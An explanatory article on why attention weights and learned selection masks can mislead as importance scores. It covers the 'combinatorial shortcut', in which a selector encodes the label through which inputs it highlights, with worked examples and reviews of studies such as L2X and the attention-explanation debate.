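# Combinatorial shortcuts in attention: how learned importance scores can mislead

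## What do attention weights and learned masks claim to show?

Many machine-learning models multiply each part of their input by a learned number before they compute an answer. A large number lets most of that part through, and a zero blocks it. The numbers are easy to display beside a sentence or over a photograph, so people often read them as scores of how much each part mattered to the prediction. Interpretability researchers have argued for years about whether that reading is correct. It can fail because of a combinatorial shortcut, in which the rest of the model gets information about the answer from which inputs are highlighted, beyond the information in the inputs themselves.

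### Inputs, weights and masks

A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an image model's inputs are pixels, sometimes grouped into square patches. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the term feature attribution to any method that scores each of these inputs by its effect on the model's output. Attention weights are tempting to use as these scores because the model already computes them.

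Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, write attention in a form that makes the multiplication explicit:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{Mask}(Q,K)\odot V$$

The values $V$ hold the content of each input. The model compares the keys $K$, one vector per input, with a query $Q$ (such as an encoded question) to obtain the weights. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights together form the mask, and most networks then sum the masked values.

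In the three-word review "a dull film", comparing the query with the keys might give the words scores of 0, 2 and 1. The softmax function is usually applied next. It raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Here they are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Real values are vectors with many entries, but this example uses a single number for each word's sentiment: 0, −2 and 0.5. The masked values are then 0, −1.33 and 0.12. Their sum is −1.21, so the model classifies the review as negative. Someone who looks at the weights will conclude that "dull" contributed most to the prediction, and in this toy case they are right.

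The example above used soft attention, which gives every word some weight. Hard attention uses a mask of zeros and ones. With the mask (0, 1, 0), the masked values are 0, −2 and 0, and the first and third words never reach the rest of the model. Hard masks look cleaner as explanations but are harder to train, because a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient (the slope that training follows to improve the model). In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) studied sparse attention as a compromise. It gives some inputs a weight of exactly zero and still allows ordinary gradient training. They also point out that showing only the few largest softmax weights filters the weights after the model has used them. The small weights also affected the model's computation, and a review of several hundred words has many of them.

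### Selector and predictor

We can divide such a model into two parts. The selector reads the whole input and produces the mask. The predictor receives the masked input and predicts the label.

Sometimes the selector and the predictor are both in one classifier, and engineers train them together on a single prediction loss (joint training). In rationalisation, the strictest version, the selector extracts a piece of text, called the rationale, and the predictor uses only that piece. Treviso and Martins consider these embedded explainers arguably more faithful, since the part that explains the prediction also helps to produce it.

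The other use is to explain a black-box model, which is already trained and which the explainer can only query. This setup has three parts: the black-box model, a selector that picks inputs, and a predictor that learns to reproduce the black-box model's outputs from the picked inputs. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) describes L2X, the best-known example, this way, with the selector and predictor trained to mimic a fixed classifier. Because the predictor only substitutes for the black-box model, the two may produce different outputs from the same masked input.

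### How L2X picks its inputs

In *Learning to Explain* (L2X), Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) try to find, for each example, the $k$ inputs that have the highest mutual information with the black-box model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An exhaustive search is impractical because there are more than $10^{19}$ ways to choose 10 words from a 400-word review, so L2X trains a selector instead. One round of training works as follows.

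1. The selector reads the full input and gives every position a score.
2. L2X adds random noise to the scores, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and passes them through a softmax with a low temperature (0.1 in the experiments). The result is nearly 1 at one position and nearly 0 elsewhere. This is the Gumbel-softmax relaxation: it behaves like a random pick, but it is smooth, so gradients can pass through it.
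3. L2X repeats the draw $k$ times and keeps the largest value at each position. For $k=2$ and three words, the draws (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) give the mask (0.90, 0.97, 0.04).
4. The predictor receives the input multiplied by this mask and outputs a probability for each class.
5. The loss compares those probabilities with the black-box model's probabilities for the full input, and training adjusts the selector and the predictor together.

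In symbols, with $V$ now standing for the mask, $g_\alpha$ for the predictor, $\theta$ for the selector's parameters and $P_m$ for the black-box model, L2X maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y P_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha(V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X,\;y)\Big]$$

where $\zeta$ is the noise. After training the noise goes away, and the $k$ positions with the highest scores become the explanation.

Because the draws are independent, several can land on the same position, leaving fewer than $k$ distinct inputs. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) reports a review with fewer than $k$ words, where L2X dropped some words even though it could have kept them all, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. The defect is minor, since a better sampling procedure raised L2X's accuracy by up to one percentage point.

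A more serious condition concerns the predictor. The objective above is only a lower bound on the mutual information. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives two requirements for the information-theoretic interpretation to hold. The black-box model must give the true probabilities of the label given the full input, and the predictor must give the true probabilities of the label given the values of the selected inputs. A predictor that uses anything besides those values violates the second requirement.

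Chen and colleagues introduced post-hoc accuracy to check the explanations. They keep the selected inputs, set everything else to zero, feed the result to the original black-box model, and count how often it predicts the same class as for the full input. The measure uses neither the true label nor the L2X predictor.

On IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews averaging 231 words and labelled positive or negative, ten selected words were enough to reproduce a convolutional network's output for over 90% of test reviews. For a second network, built on sentences, one selected sentence reproduced the output for about 85%. On images of handwritten threes and eights, 4 of 49 patches were enough for 95.8%. Each task has two classes, so a method that selected nothing useful could still score around 50%. Chen and colleagues also showed the ten words to human annotators, whose guesses matched the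 model's output for 84.4% of reviews, slightly above the 83.3% for people who read the full text. The human result is decent evidence that the words are readable as sentiment, but weaker evidence that the model relied on them in the original review. High post-hoc accuracy, meaning agreement between the model's outputs on the selected and full inputs, doesn't establish that reliance either.

### What the reading takes for granted

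Anyone who reads a mask as importance assumes that the masked output carries information mainly from the highlighted content. Bai and colleagues call this assumption critical. Under this assumption, if "dull" has weight 0.67, the output passed downstream should contain mostly the content of "dull".

This can go wrong in at least two ways. First, the mask is computed from the whole input, so its pattern may carry information of its own, which makes the combinatorial shortcut possible. Second, the values may contain information about more than one word. In many text models, an encoder processes the sentence before attention is applied, so the vector at the position of "dull" may already contain information about every other word. A heatmap drawn over the original words doesn't show this mixing.

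### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions. For each example, they ranked the words by attention and compared that ranking with rankings based on gradients (how strongly the output responds to a slight change in a word) and on deleting each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB, the correlation averaged about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was close to 0.1 with gradients. A simpler encoder that handles each word separately reached about 0.65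 on both datasets, which suggests that the mixing of information between words accounts for much of the low agreement.

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights of trained models, and often the prediction barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and frequently found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", with effectively the same prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model had found the disease, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words strongly indicated diabetes. Jain and Wallace warned that gradients are not a gold standard, and that the attention layer might never produce the substitute weights.

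Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, built their reply on that second weakness. A trained network computes its weights with parameters that it learned alongside everything else, they argued, and changing the weights by hand for one example at a time does not show that any trained model would behave that way. They also held that attention offers an explanation, with no promise that it is the only one. They proposed four tests:

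- They fixed all weights to be equal. On news topics the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) went from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention had almost nothing to explain there. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any adversary. For diabetes-negative notes they varied a lot.
- They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions with different weights. Such models existed for all four datasets they tried, though Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how far the weights could move.
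- They took weights from a trained BiLSTM, froze them, and used them to guide a simple network that handles each word separately. On IMDB this network scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones.

The last result is the best evidence in the paper that trained weights mean something. But the BiLSTM had read the entire review before it set the weights, so the simple network may have gained from information in the pattern of the weights as well as from being pointed to useful words. The experiment cannot separate these effects. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They accepted that their adversarial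 models should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their effect on the output. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the top-weighted vector usually had more effect than removing a random one, but with their hierarchical recurrent models, neither removal changed the class in 84 to 90% of test examples. They also removed vectors one after another until the class changed. In 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention for most test examples. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded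 that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

In a later test, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) found more support for attention weights as explanations. For *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, they grouped the vectors in a dataset by attention rank, with all the top-weighted vectors together, then all the second-ranked ones, and so on. They estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output, then compared the ordering by attention with the ordering by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's correlation that counts the top ranks more heavily. The correlation averaged 0.80 for additive attention, which scores inputs with a small neural network, and 0.74 for a deeper variant, but only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use. The weights were unreliable guides when they were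 close in value.

These correlations describe averages over a dataset, so they do not show that the top weight is right for a particular sentence. Like Serrano and Smith's results, they also concern encoded vectors and do not establish whether the same holds for the original words.

### Two questions under one name

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing which inputs matter to the model with which inputs are informative in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) separates the two with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). The paper computes two kinds of Shapley value, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each one adds when they are added in different orders. The interventional kind breaks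 the statistical links between known and missing inputs, so it gives BMI exactly zero. The observational kind keeps those links, so it gives BMI credit for being correlated with inputs the model uses.

Both answers are valid, but they serve different purposes. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what would change the bank's model, and in a test on real loan data, the interventional scores identified changes that lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. A biologist looking for genes that drive a drug response cares little about any particular model. In a test with 1,000 genes and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them, the observational scores recovered more of those 40. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the choice as a "well-known tension" and notes that without access to the model, only the data-based answer is available.

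The experiments on attention divide the same way. Serrano and Smith changed a model's attention weights and watched its output, which addresses the first question. Wen and colleagues measured statistical dependence, but a vector can be highly informative about an output without causing it. L2X involves both kinds of test, since its training objective rewards selecting inputs from which a new predictor can guess the black-box model's output, while its post-hoc accuracy is measured with the black-box model itself.

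An input can predict a model's answer perfectly without affecting it. Suppose a model adds two numbers and answers yes if the total is positive, and the data include a third column that records the total but that the model does not use. If L2X must select a single input, it should pick the third column, since that column predicts the answer perfectly. But if the black-box model receives only that column, with the other two set to zero, it computes a total of zero every time.

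## What is a combinatorial shortcut, and why does training produce one?

Like that unused third column, a highlighted word can predict the answer even though its content has nothing to do with how the model reached it. Bai and colleagues introduce the combinatorial shortcut with an extreme case. A selector reads a whole text, works out whether it is positive or negative, and highlights the first word if it is positive or the last word if it is negative, whatever that word is. The predictor only has to check whether the mask kept the first word or the last.

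For the review "This film bored everyone in the room", the selector predicts negative and produces the mask (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The predictor receives only "room", in the seventh position, and correctly outputs "negative". Anyone who reads the mask as importance would conclude that "room" made the review negative. Such a model can be very accurate because it is as accurate as the selector's own classification, and the selector has access to every word.

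A shortcut can also be partial, with the predictor taking part of its answer from the word "bored" and part from the fact that the selector chose it. Bai and colleagues credit two earlier papers with noticing that attention can degenerate in this way, but write that neither analysed why. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) call the same fault encoding. In their account, the selector makes the classification decision and sends it to the predictor using the mask as a binary code. Their example is L2X, which classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel.

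The predictor never receives the mask as a separate input, so it has to recover the mask's pattern from the masked text. With a hard mask this is easy, since every position but one holds a zero. Some methods replace hidden inputs with a special symbol that never occurs in the data, which makes the pattern fully visible. Summing the masked values can hide the pattern, because the sum of one highlighted word and six zeros is the same wherever the word stood. Bai and colleagues explain in a footnote two ways the sum can still carry a trace of the position. Different words tend to occur at different positions (far more reviews begin with "This" than end with it), and many models add a code for the position to each word's vector.

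### The mask that an explanation should show

To say what goes wrong, Bai and colleagues first define what a correct mask would be. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label and $m$ a mask from some permitted set, such as all masks that select one word. If positive counts as 1 and negative as 0, then $\mathbb{E}(Y\mid x\odot m)$ is the probability that a text is positive, given only what the mask lets through. One mask is better than another for this example if it gives a lower loss $\mathcal{L}$, and the ideal mask is the best of all:

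$$m^*=\arg\min_m\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}(Y\mid x\odot m),\,y\big)$$

The definition holds only if the probability is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it reflects the content of the selected words and not how they were selected.

In a small invented example, every text has five words, and half of the texts are positive. The first and last words are neutral. Each of the three middle words is either positive or negative, and each agrees with the label 80% of the time, independently of the others. The mask may select one word. We use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and 0.693 when the predictor gives each label a probability of 0.5.

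Suppose the words in a text are, in order, neutral, positive, positive, negative and neutral, and the text's label is positive. If the mask selects a neutral word, the probability of a positive label stays at 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Selecting a positive word raises the probability to 0.8, with a loss of 0.223, while selecting the negative word lowers it to 0.2, with a loss of 1.609. The ideal mask therefore selects one of the two positive words, which is what most people would want from an explanation.

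The ideal mask also leaks the label, because the formula for $m^*$ contains it. One in five texts with this pattern of words has a negative label, and for those the ideal mask selects the negative word. The mask selects a middle word only when that word agrees with the label, and at least one of the three middle words agrees in 99.2% of texts. Anyone who knows this rule can therefore read the label off the selected word with certainty in 99.2% of texts, while the best possible classifier that reads all five words is right in only 89.6%.

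*Don't be fooled*, a 2023 paper on label leakage in explanation methods, makes the same distinction. It describes FastSHAP, a network that estimates Shapley values quickly, as computing its explanations from the input and the label, and REAL-X, a selection method from Jethani and colleagues, as using the input alone. The difference matters less when $y$ is the output of a black-box model, because the input already determines that output. For labels that people assigned, Bai and colleagues' formula is better read as a test of how informative a selection was than as a way to produce one.

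### Masks as treatments

A predictor has to learn $\mathbb{E}(Y\mid x\odot m)$ from data. Bai and colleagues argue that ordinary training would give an unbiased estimate if the data contained every text under every mask, but no dataset is that large. Their alternative comes from the study of causal effects, where researchers also can't observe every person under every treatment. Those researchers assign treatments at random, which lets them estimate average effects without bias.

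Bai and colleagues treat each mask as a treatment. In an attention model, the selector assigns the masks after reading the text, so training is a non-randomised experiment. They compare this to a study of uranium mining. Miners are usually stronger than other people, so a researcher who compares the life spans of miners and non-miners may find no difference and conclude that mining does no harm. Strength affects both who becomes a miner and how long they live. In the attention model, the unselected words play the same role as strength because they affect which mask the selector assigns and are correlated with the label.

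The five-word example shows how large the bias can be. The majority of the three middle words matches the label in 89.6% of texts ($0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2$). Suppose the selector highlights the first word when that majority is positive and the last word when it is negative. Then 89.6% of the texts with the first word highlighted are positive, so the predictor learns that probability, although the neutral word on its own would justify only 50%.

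Bias appears even when the selector picks sensible words. If it always picks a middle word that agrees with the majority, a visible positive word means a positive label 89.6% of the time. The word alone would imply 80%, and the selection adds the other 9.6 percentage points.

In the second step that Bai and colleagues describe, the selector trains against the predictor's biased estimates, so it learns to choose masks that do well under those estimates. The new masks then give the predictor another non-random sample to learn from. The name "combinatorial shortcut" refers to these non-random combinations of inputs and masks.

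Bai and colleagues borrow the argument about randomisation from the study of treatments, but the comparison is imperfect. A medicine changes what happens to a patient, whereas hiding words doesn't change whether a review is positive, so a mask has no causal effect on the label in that sense. A jointly trained predictor may also be perfectly calibrated for the masks it receives. Its predictions are biased only as estimates of how the selected words would relate to the label if their selection had been unrelated to the text. Importance scores are meant to measure that relationship, so the criticism holds.

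### Why the loss gives no reason to prefer the informative word

Datasets rarely record which words or pixels are important. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) traces joint training to this scarcity: without such records, developers optimise the accuracy of the prediction together with the sparsity of the selection, and hope that importance follows. Jethani and colleagues write the common objective as

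$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the masked input, $q_{\text{pred}}$ is the predictor's probability for the label, $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of selected inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. L2X selects a fixed number of inputs, so it needs no penalty. Neither the prediction term nor the penalty depends on whether the predictor got its information from the selected values or from which inputs were selected.

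In the five-word example we can work out what follows. A selector that highlights a random middle word among those agreeing with the majority lets a jointly trained predictor be right 89.6% of the time, at a confidence of 89.6%. A selector that highlights the first or last word as a code for the majority gives exactly the same result. In both cases the average log loss is

$$-0.896\ln 0.896-0.104\ln 0.104\approx 0.334$$

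The penalty is equal as well, since each mask selects one word. A predictor that learned from random masks would separate the two selectors clearly:

| What the selector highlights | Average loss, predictor trained on random masks | Average loss, predictor trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| A middle word chosen at random | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A middle word that agrees with the majority | 0.367 | 0.334 |
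| The first word for a positive majority, the last for a negative one | 0.693 | 0.334 |

The middle column is for a predictor that has learned the probabilities exactly, which is harder with real texts than with five invented words. For that predictor, the neutral words are useless and the informative word is clearly better, but joint training removes this difference entirely.

Highlighting the informative word can at best tie with a code based on position here. When all three middle words agree, the majority is right 98.5% of the time, but when they split two to one, it is right only 80% of the time. A predictor that could distinguish these cases could adjust its confidence and lower its average loss to 0.282. The selector can signal the case through the position it highlights, using four positions to mean unanimous positive, split positive, split negative and unanimous negative. This code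 uses no information from the highlighted words, yet it beats a selector that simply picks a word on the majority's side. How much such a code can convey depends on how many different masks are available.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) supports the general point in another kind of model, self-explainable graph neural networks. These models take a network of connected points, such as a molecule, and output both a label and the part of the network that is supposed to explain it. The paper shows that many of them can achieve optimal true risk, meaning the lowest possible expected error on new data, with explanations that are unrelated to how the model infers the label. So a larger dataset wouldn't necessarily help, because giving such explanations doesn't have to increase the model's expected error.

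In rationalisation, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) finds a closely related fault and also attributes it to sampling. Training the two parts together can create a correlation between the extracted text and the label, even when the text and label are semantically unrelated in the original data. The better-known spurious correlations are already in the dataset, as when reviews of one actor's films are mostly negative. Cleaning the data would remove those, but not a correlation that the selector introduces during training.

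### How a code gets started

When solutions have equal losses at the end of training, we can't use those losses to predict which one training will reach. Nothing in the model's design assigns the first word to positive texts, so the code has to develop from some accident.

Consider a selector that highlights only the first and last words of our five-word texts. At the start its choices are nearly random, but by chance it highlights the first word in 55% of texts with a positive majority and in 45% of texts with a negative one. Training then proceeds roughly like this:

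1. The predictor finds that texts with the first word showing are positive slightly more often than not, and moves its estimate from 50% to 54%.
2. For a text with a positive majority, highlighting the first word now gives an expected loss of 0.63, and highlighting the last word gives 0.76.
3. The gradient therefore pushes the selector towards the first word for such texts, and the 55% rises.
4. The predictor meets a stronger association and becomes more confident, which widens the gap between the two losses and pushes the selector further.

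The process can stop only when the code is complete and the loss has fallen to 0.334. If the initial accident had been the opposite, the first word would have come to mean "negative".

In this example, however, training would probably find the informative words before it found a code. Under nearly random selection, the predictor soon learns that a positive middle word means a positive label 80% of the time, while it learns nothing from the neutral words. The selector then gains much more from the middle words (0.367 against 0.693) than from a small accidental pattern at the ends of the text. The code could still emerge later, when the selector starts to encode its confidence in the position of the informative word it selects.

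The head start shrinks when the evidence is spread thinly over many inputs. With 101 middle words that each agree with the label 60% of the time, the majority is right in about 98% of texts. At the start of training, a word on the majority's side lowers the loss only to about 0.52, compared with 0.69 for a neutral word. By the end, either solution reaches a loss of about 0.10. Even the sensible-looking solution is then mostly a code, because the selected word alone would justify only 60% confidence and the rest comes from the selector's choice of it. Long reviews and images are probably closer to this case than to the five-word one, since a single pixel is only weakly related to the digit shown.

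The form of the loss also affects the course of training. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) compared training under soft and hard attention, with a "focus" model as the selector and a "classification" model as the predictor. With soft attention, the focus model improved quickly at first and faltered later; with hard attention, it did the opposite. They attribute the difference to how the classification model develops while the focus model stays fixed. They did not study shortcuts, but their result makes it likely that two losses with the same aim can produce different masks from the same data.

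### The default-token experiment

Bai and colleagues tested whether attention models learn such codes, using IMDB film reviews. They added four default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. Attention could place weight only on these tokens and the first five words of the review, but the query came from an encoder that read the entire text. Because the default tokens are the same in every review, their content can't help distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so a model whose attention marks useful content should give them little weight.

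They ran the experiment with two encoders. One simply adds up the vectors of all the words (pooling). The other is a recurrent convolutional neural network, or RCNN, which has trainable parameters and takes word order into account. The word vectors came from GloVe, a published set of vectors computed from how words occur together in large collections of text. Bai and colleagues kept them fixed, because otherwise training could have changed the vectors of the default tokens and turned them into sentiment words. They trained soft attention for 25 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged the results of ten runs:

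| Encoder | Label | A | B | C | D | All default tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Pooling | negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| RCNN | positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| RCNN | negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

Attention spread evenly over the nine permitted tokens would give the default tokens 44%, and three of the four totals are well above that. The difference between the classes is better evidence than the totals. A model might put weight on a meaningless token because no other token is useful, but then the weight should be about the same for positive and negative reviews. With pooling, "A" received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones. The vector for "A" never changes, so only its weight can carry that difference to the predictor. The attention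 layer was trained only through the prediction loss, so it probably would not have separated the classes so sharply unless the predictor was using the separation. Bai and colleagues conclude that attention had become another kind of encoding layer. Changing the trained models' attention weights by hand and observing the predictions would have tested this more directly than measuring the shares does.

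Bai and colleagues write that the models place more than half of their attention on the default tokens. For the RCNN, this is true only of the average over the two classes, which was 51.1%. On positive reviews the share was 17.0%, far below the 44% that uniform attention would give. The RCNN could still be using a shortcut, because a code for two classes needs only one signal. If heavy weight on "B", "C" and "D" means negative, then weight anywhere else, including on the opening words of the review, can mean positive. But the RCNN may instead have found something useful in the opening words of positive reviews, and we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

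The ten runs agreed on which token stood for which class. If "A" had meant positive in half of the runs and negative in the other half, the averages would have been about equal. The agreement needs explaining, because an arbitrary code should vary with the starting point. Bai and colleagues suggest that the GloVe vectors of the four tokens are slightly asymmetric. For example, the vector for "A" may lie a little closer to "good" than to "bad". A predictor that had learned anything from real sentiment words would then treat extra weight on "A" as mildly positive from the start, and training could develop the same code from this bias in every run. If so, the default tokens are not entirely neutral for the predictor, which makes them a less pure test than they seem. The main inference still holds, because a token that appears in every review can't distinguish reviews by its content, even if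 that content is slightly positive or negative.

All of these figures describe the training reviews, which Bai and colleagues chose deliberately to show how the models fit the data. But a trainable encoder can memorise some of its training texts over 25 passes, and its attention could then encode remembered labels as well as detected sentiment. The two classes might therefore look less distinct on new reviews. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation for the separation, though, because the pooling encoder shows it most clearly. That encoder only adds up fixed vectors, so it has much less room to memorise.

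The restriction to five words is a more serious limitation of the experiment. Attention could reach only about 2% of an average review, and people often open a review by saying when or why they saw the film. The encoder had the whole review, so the selector had plenty of information about the label but almost no informative words to point at. These conditions are nearly ideal for a shortcut. The result is good evidence that ordinary training will produce a code under them without anyone designing it. It doesn't show how often the same happens when attention can reach every word, where informative words would again have an advantage. A version with the four default tokens and the full review would have measured that. Bai and colleagues instead kept the five-word set-up and tried two remedies, each of which reduced the default tokens' share of attention to 17% or less.

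## How much can the choice of inputs reveal without their content?

In the default-token experiment, a code had to distinguish only two classes, and attention could place its weight on nine tokens. Most models have far more inputs, and the number of possible masks grows very quickly as inputs are added. We can work out how much a mask could reveal by treating it as a message from the selector to the predictor and counting the possible messages.

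### Counting the messages

Information theory measures messages in bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and $N$ equally likely possibilities need $\log_2 N$ bits. Naming one of the ten digits takes about 3.3 bits. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels. The choice of which single pixel to highlight can therefore carry $\log_2 784\approx 9.6$ bits, almost three times what the digit requires.

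If the selector may highlight up to $k$ of $D$ inputs, the capacity in bits is

$$\log_2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{D}{i}$$

where $\binom{D}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ inputs out of $D$. The term for $i=0$ is the mask that hides everything, which can also serve as a message. With no limit on $k$, the sum is $2^D$ and the capacity is $D$ bits.

The same arithmetic applies to Chen and colleagues' settings for L2X. The table counts only masks with exactly the permitted number of inputs, which make up nearly all of the total when that number is above one.

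| Task | Selection | Possible masks | Capacity | Needed for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 of 15 sentences | 15 | 3.9 bits | 1 bit |
| Threes and eights | 4 of 49 patches | 211,876 | 17.7 bits | 1 bit |
| Film reviews | 10 of 400 words | about $2.6\times10^{19}$ | 64.5 bits | 1 bit |

Choosing even one sentence out of fifteen can convey more than enough information to encode the label, but that doesn't mean L2X used such a code in these experiments. Chen and colleagues measured post-hoc accuracy with the black-box model, which had never been trained alongside the selector, so an arbitrary code would have been unlikely to score well.

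### Why one input can be enough

Jethani and colleagues proved what this spare capacity does to the best solution under joint training. Their first lemma has three conditions. The label is a deterministic function of the input, there are no more classes than inputs, and the penalty increases with every additional input selected. Under these conditions, the optimal selector highlights at most one input in each example. The proof constructs a code:

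1. The selector has the whole input, so it can work out the label exactly.
2. Each class gets its own position, which is possible because there are at least as many positions as classes.
3. The selector highlights the position for the correct class, and the predictor gives that class a probability of 1. The prediction loss is then zero, the lowest possible value.
4. A solution that highlights more inputs can't lower the prediction loss any further, and it has a larger penalty.

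Suppose the label is "yes" when at least two of three numbers are positive. An honest explanation has to include at least two of the numbers, because no single number determines the label. The optimum includes at most one. But the lemma limits only how many inputs the optimum highlights, and the highlighted input may still be informative. If a single input did determine the label, an honest explanation would also need only one.

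If there are more classes than inputs, the selector may need to highlight more than one input to give each class its own mask. With five inputs and ten classes, it needs to highlight up to two, since there are only six masks with at most one highlighted input but sixteen with at most two.

Real labels are rarely certain, so Jethani and colleagues extended the argument to graded predictions. The selector can assign a different mask to each set of class probabilities that the predictor might need to output. If there are $|\Delta|$ such sets, a code exists that highlights no more than $J$ inputs, where $J$ is the smallest number for which

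$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}\binom{D}{i}\ge|\Delta|$$

A 400-word review has 401 masks that highlight at most one word, enough to encode the probability of a positive label from 0 to 100% in steps of a quarter of a percentage point. With ten digit classes, there are 92,378 ways to divide 100% among them in steps of 10 percentage points. Highlighting at most one pixel gives too few masks to encode all of these, but highlighting at most two gives 307,721, which is enough. The position codes in the five-word example did the same on a smaller scale, signalling whether the evidence was unanimous or split.

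### The one-pixel classifier

Jethani and colleagues tested L2X on all ten MNIST digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They tried selecting 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 pixels and kept the smallest number that gave accuracy within 5% of a model that used the whole image. L2X met this condition with a single pixel, reaching 96.0% accuracy compared with 97.8% for the whole-image model.

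To test how much the selected pixels reveal by themselves, Jethani and colleagues used EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random selections of pixels. Given the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X identified 11.4% of the digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy also dropped sharply when EVAL-X replaced the predictors of two other jointly trained methods, which were not restricted to a fixed number of pixels. It fell from 93.1% to 50.3% for INVASE, and from 92.8% to 56.9% for BASE-X, a control method built for the comparison. For some ones and sevens, BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none at all, so its predictor could apparently use a nearly blank image as a signal.

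The 11.4% may be somewhat too low, because the judge trained on images with about half of their pixels visible, and an image with one visible pixel is very different from those. Still, the brightness of one pixel can't identify ten digits with 96% accuracy, so nearly all of L2X's success must have come from which pixel it highlighted. The rule for choosing the number of pixels also favoured codes, because it picked the fewest pixels that kept the accuracy high.

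L2X may not have been able to use all 9.6 bits. It hides pixels by multiplying them by zero, and the background pixels in MNIST are already zero. Unless the images are rescaled first, highlighting any background pixel gives the predictor the same blank image. The code would then be limited to inked pixels, plus the blank image as one extra message. A typical digit still has more than enough inked pixels to encode ten classes.

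### Leaving out the input that decides the case

A code can also stand in for just one input while the predictor makes proper use of the others. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes an invented sentiment model that does this. When a review contains "very good", the selector highlights only "very" and the predictor outputs 1, the most positive score. For "not good", the selector highlights "not" and the output is −0.8. If "good" appears without either word, the selector highlights "good" and the output is 0.8. In all other reviews, it highlights nothing and the output is 0.

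For "The movie is very good", the explanation leaves out "good", even though the model would output 0 for a review with "very" alone. The predictor doesn't need to see "good" because the selector highlights "very" only when "good" follows. The same model gives a sensible explanation for reviews that contain a plain "good", so someone who checked only a few examples could easily miss the fault.

Jethani and colleagues proved a related result for switch features, the inputs that decide which case applies. In their example, the sign of an input $x_{11}$ determines whether the label depends on $x_1$ to $x_8$ or on $x_4$ to $x_{10}$. A complete explanation would always include $x_{11}$. But if the selector highlights $x_1$ to $x_8$ in one case and $x_4$ to $x_{10}$ in the other, the predictor can use the selection to determine which case applies, even without $x_{11}$.

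The proof compares a selector that highlights the switch feature and the inputs for the current case with one that highlights only those inputs. If each case has a different set of inputs, both selectors allow equally good predictions but the second has a smaller penalty, so the first, which gives the complete explanation, is never optimal. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the optimum never selects a switch feature. This is slightly stronger than the comparison shows, because a selector could still highlight a switch feature such as $x_{11}$ as an arbitrary code for something else.

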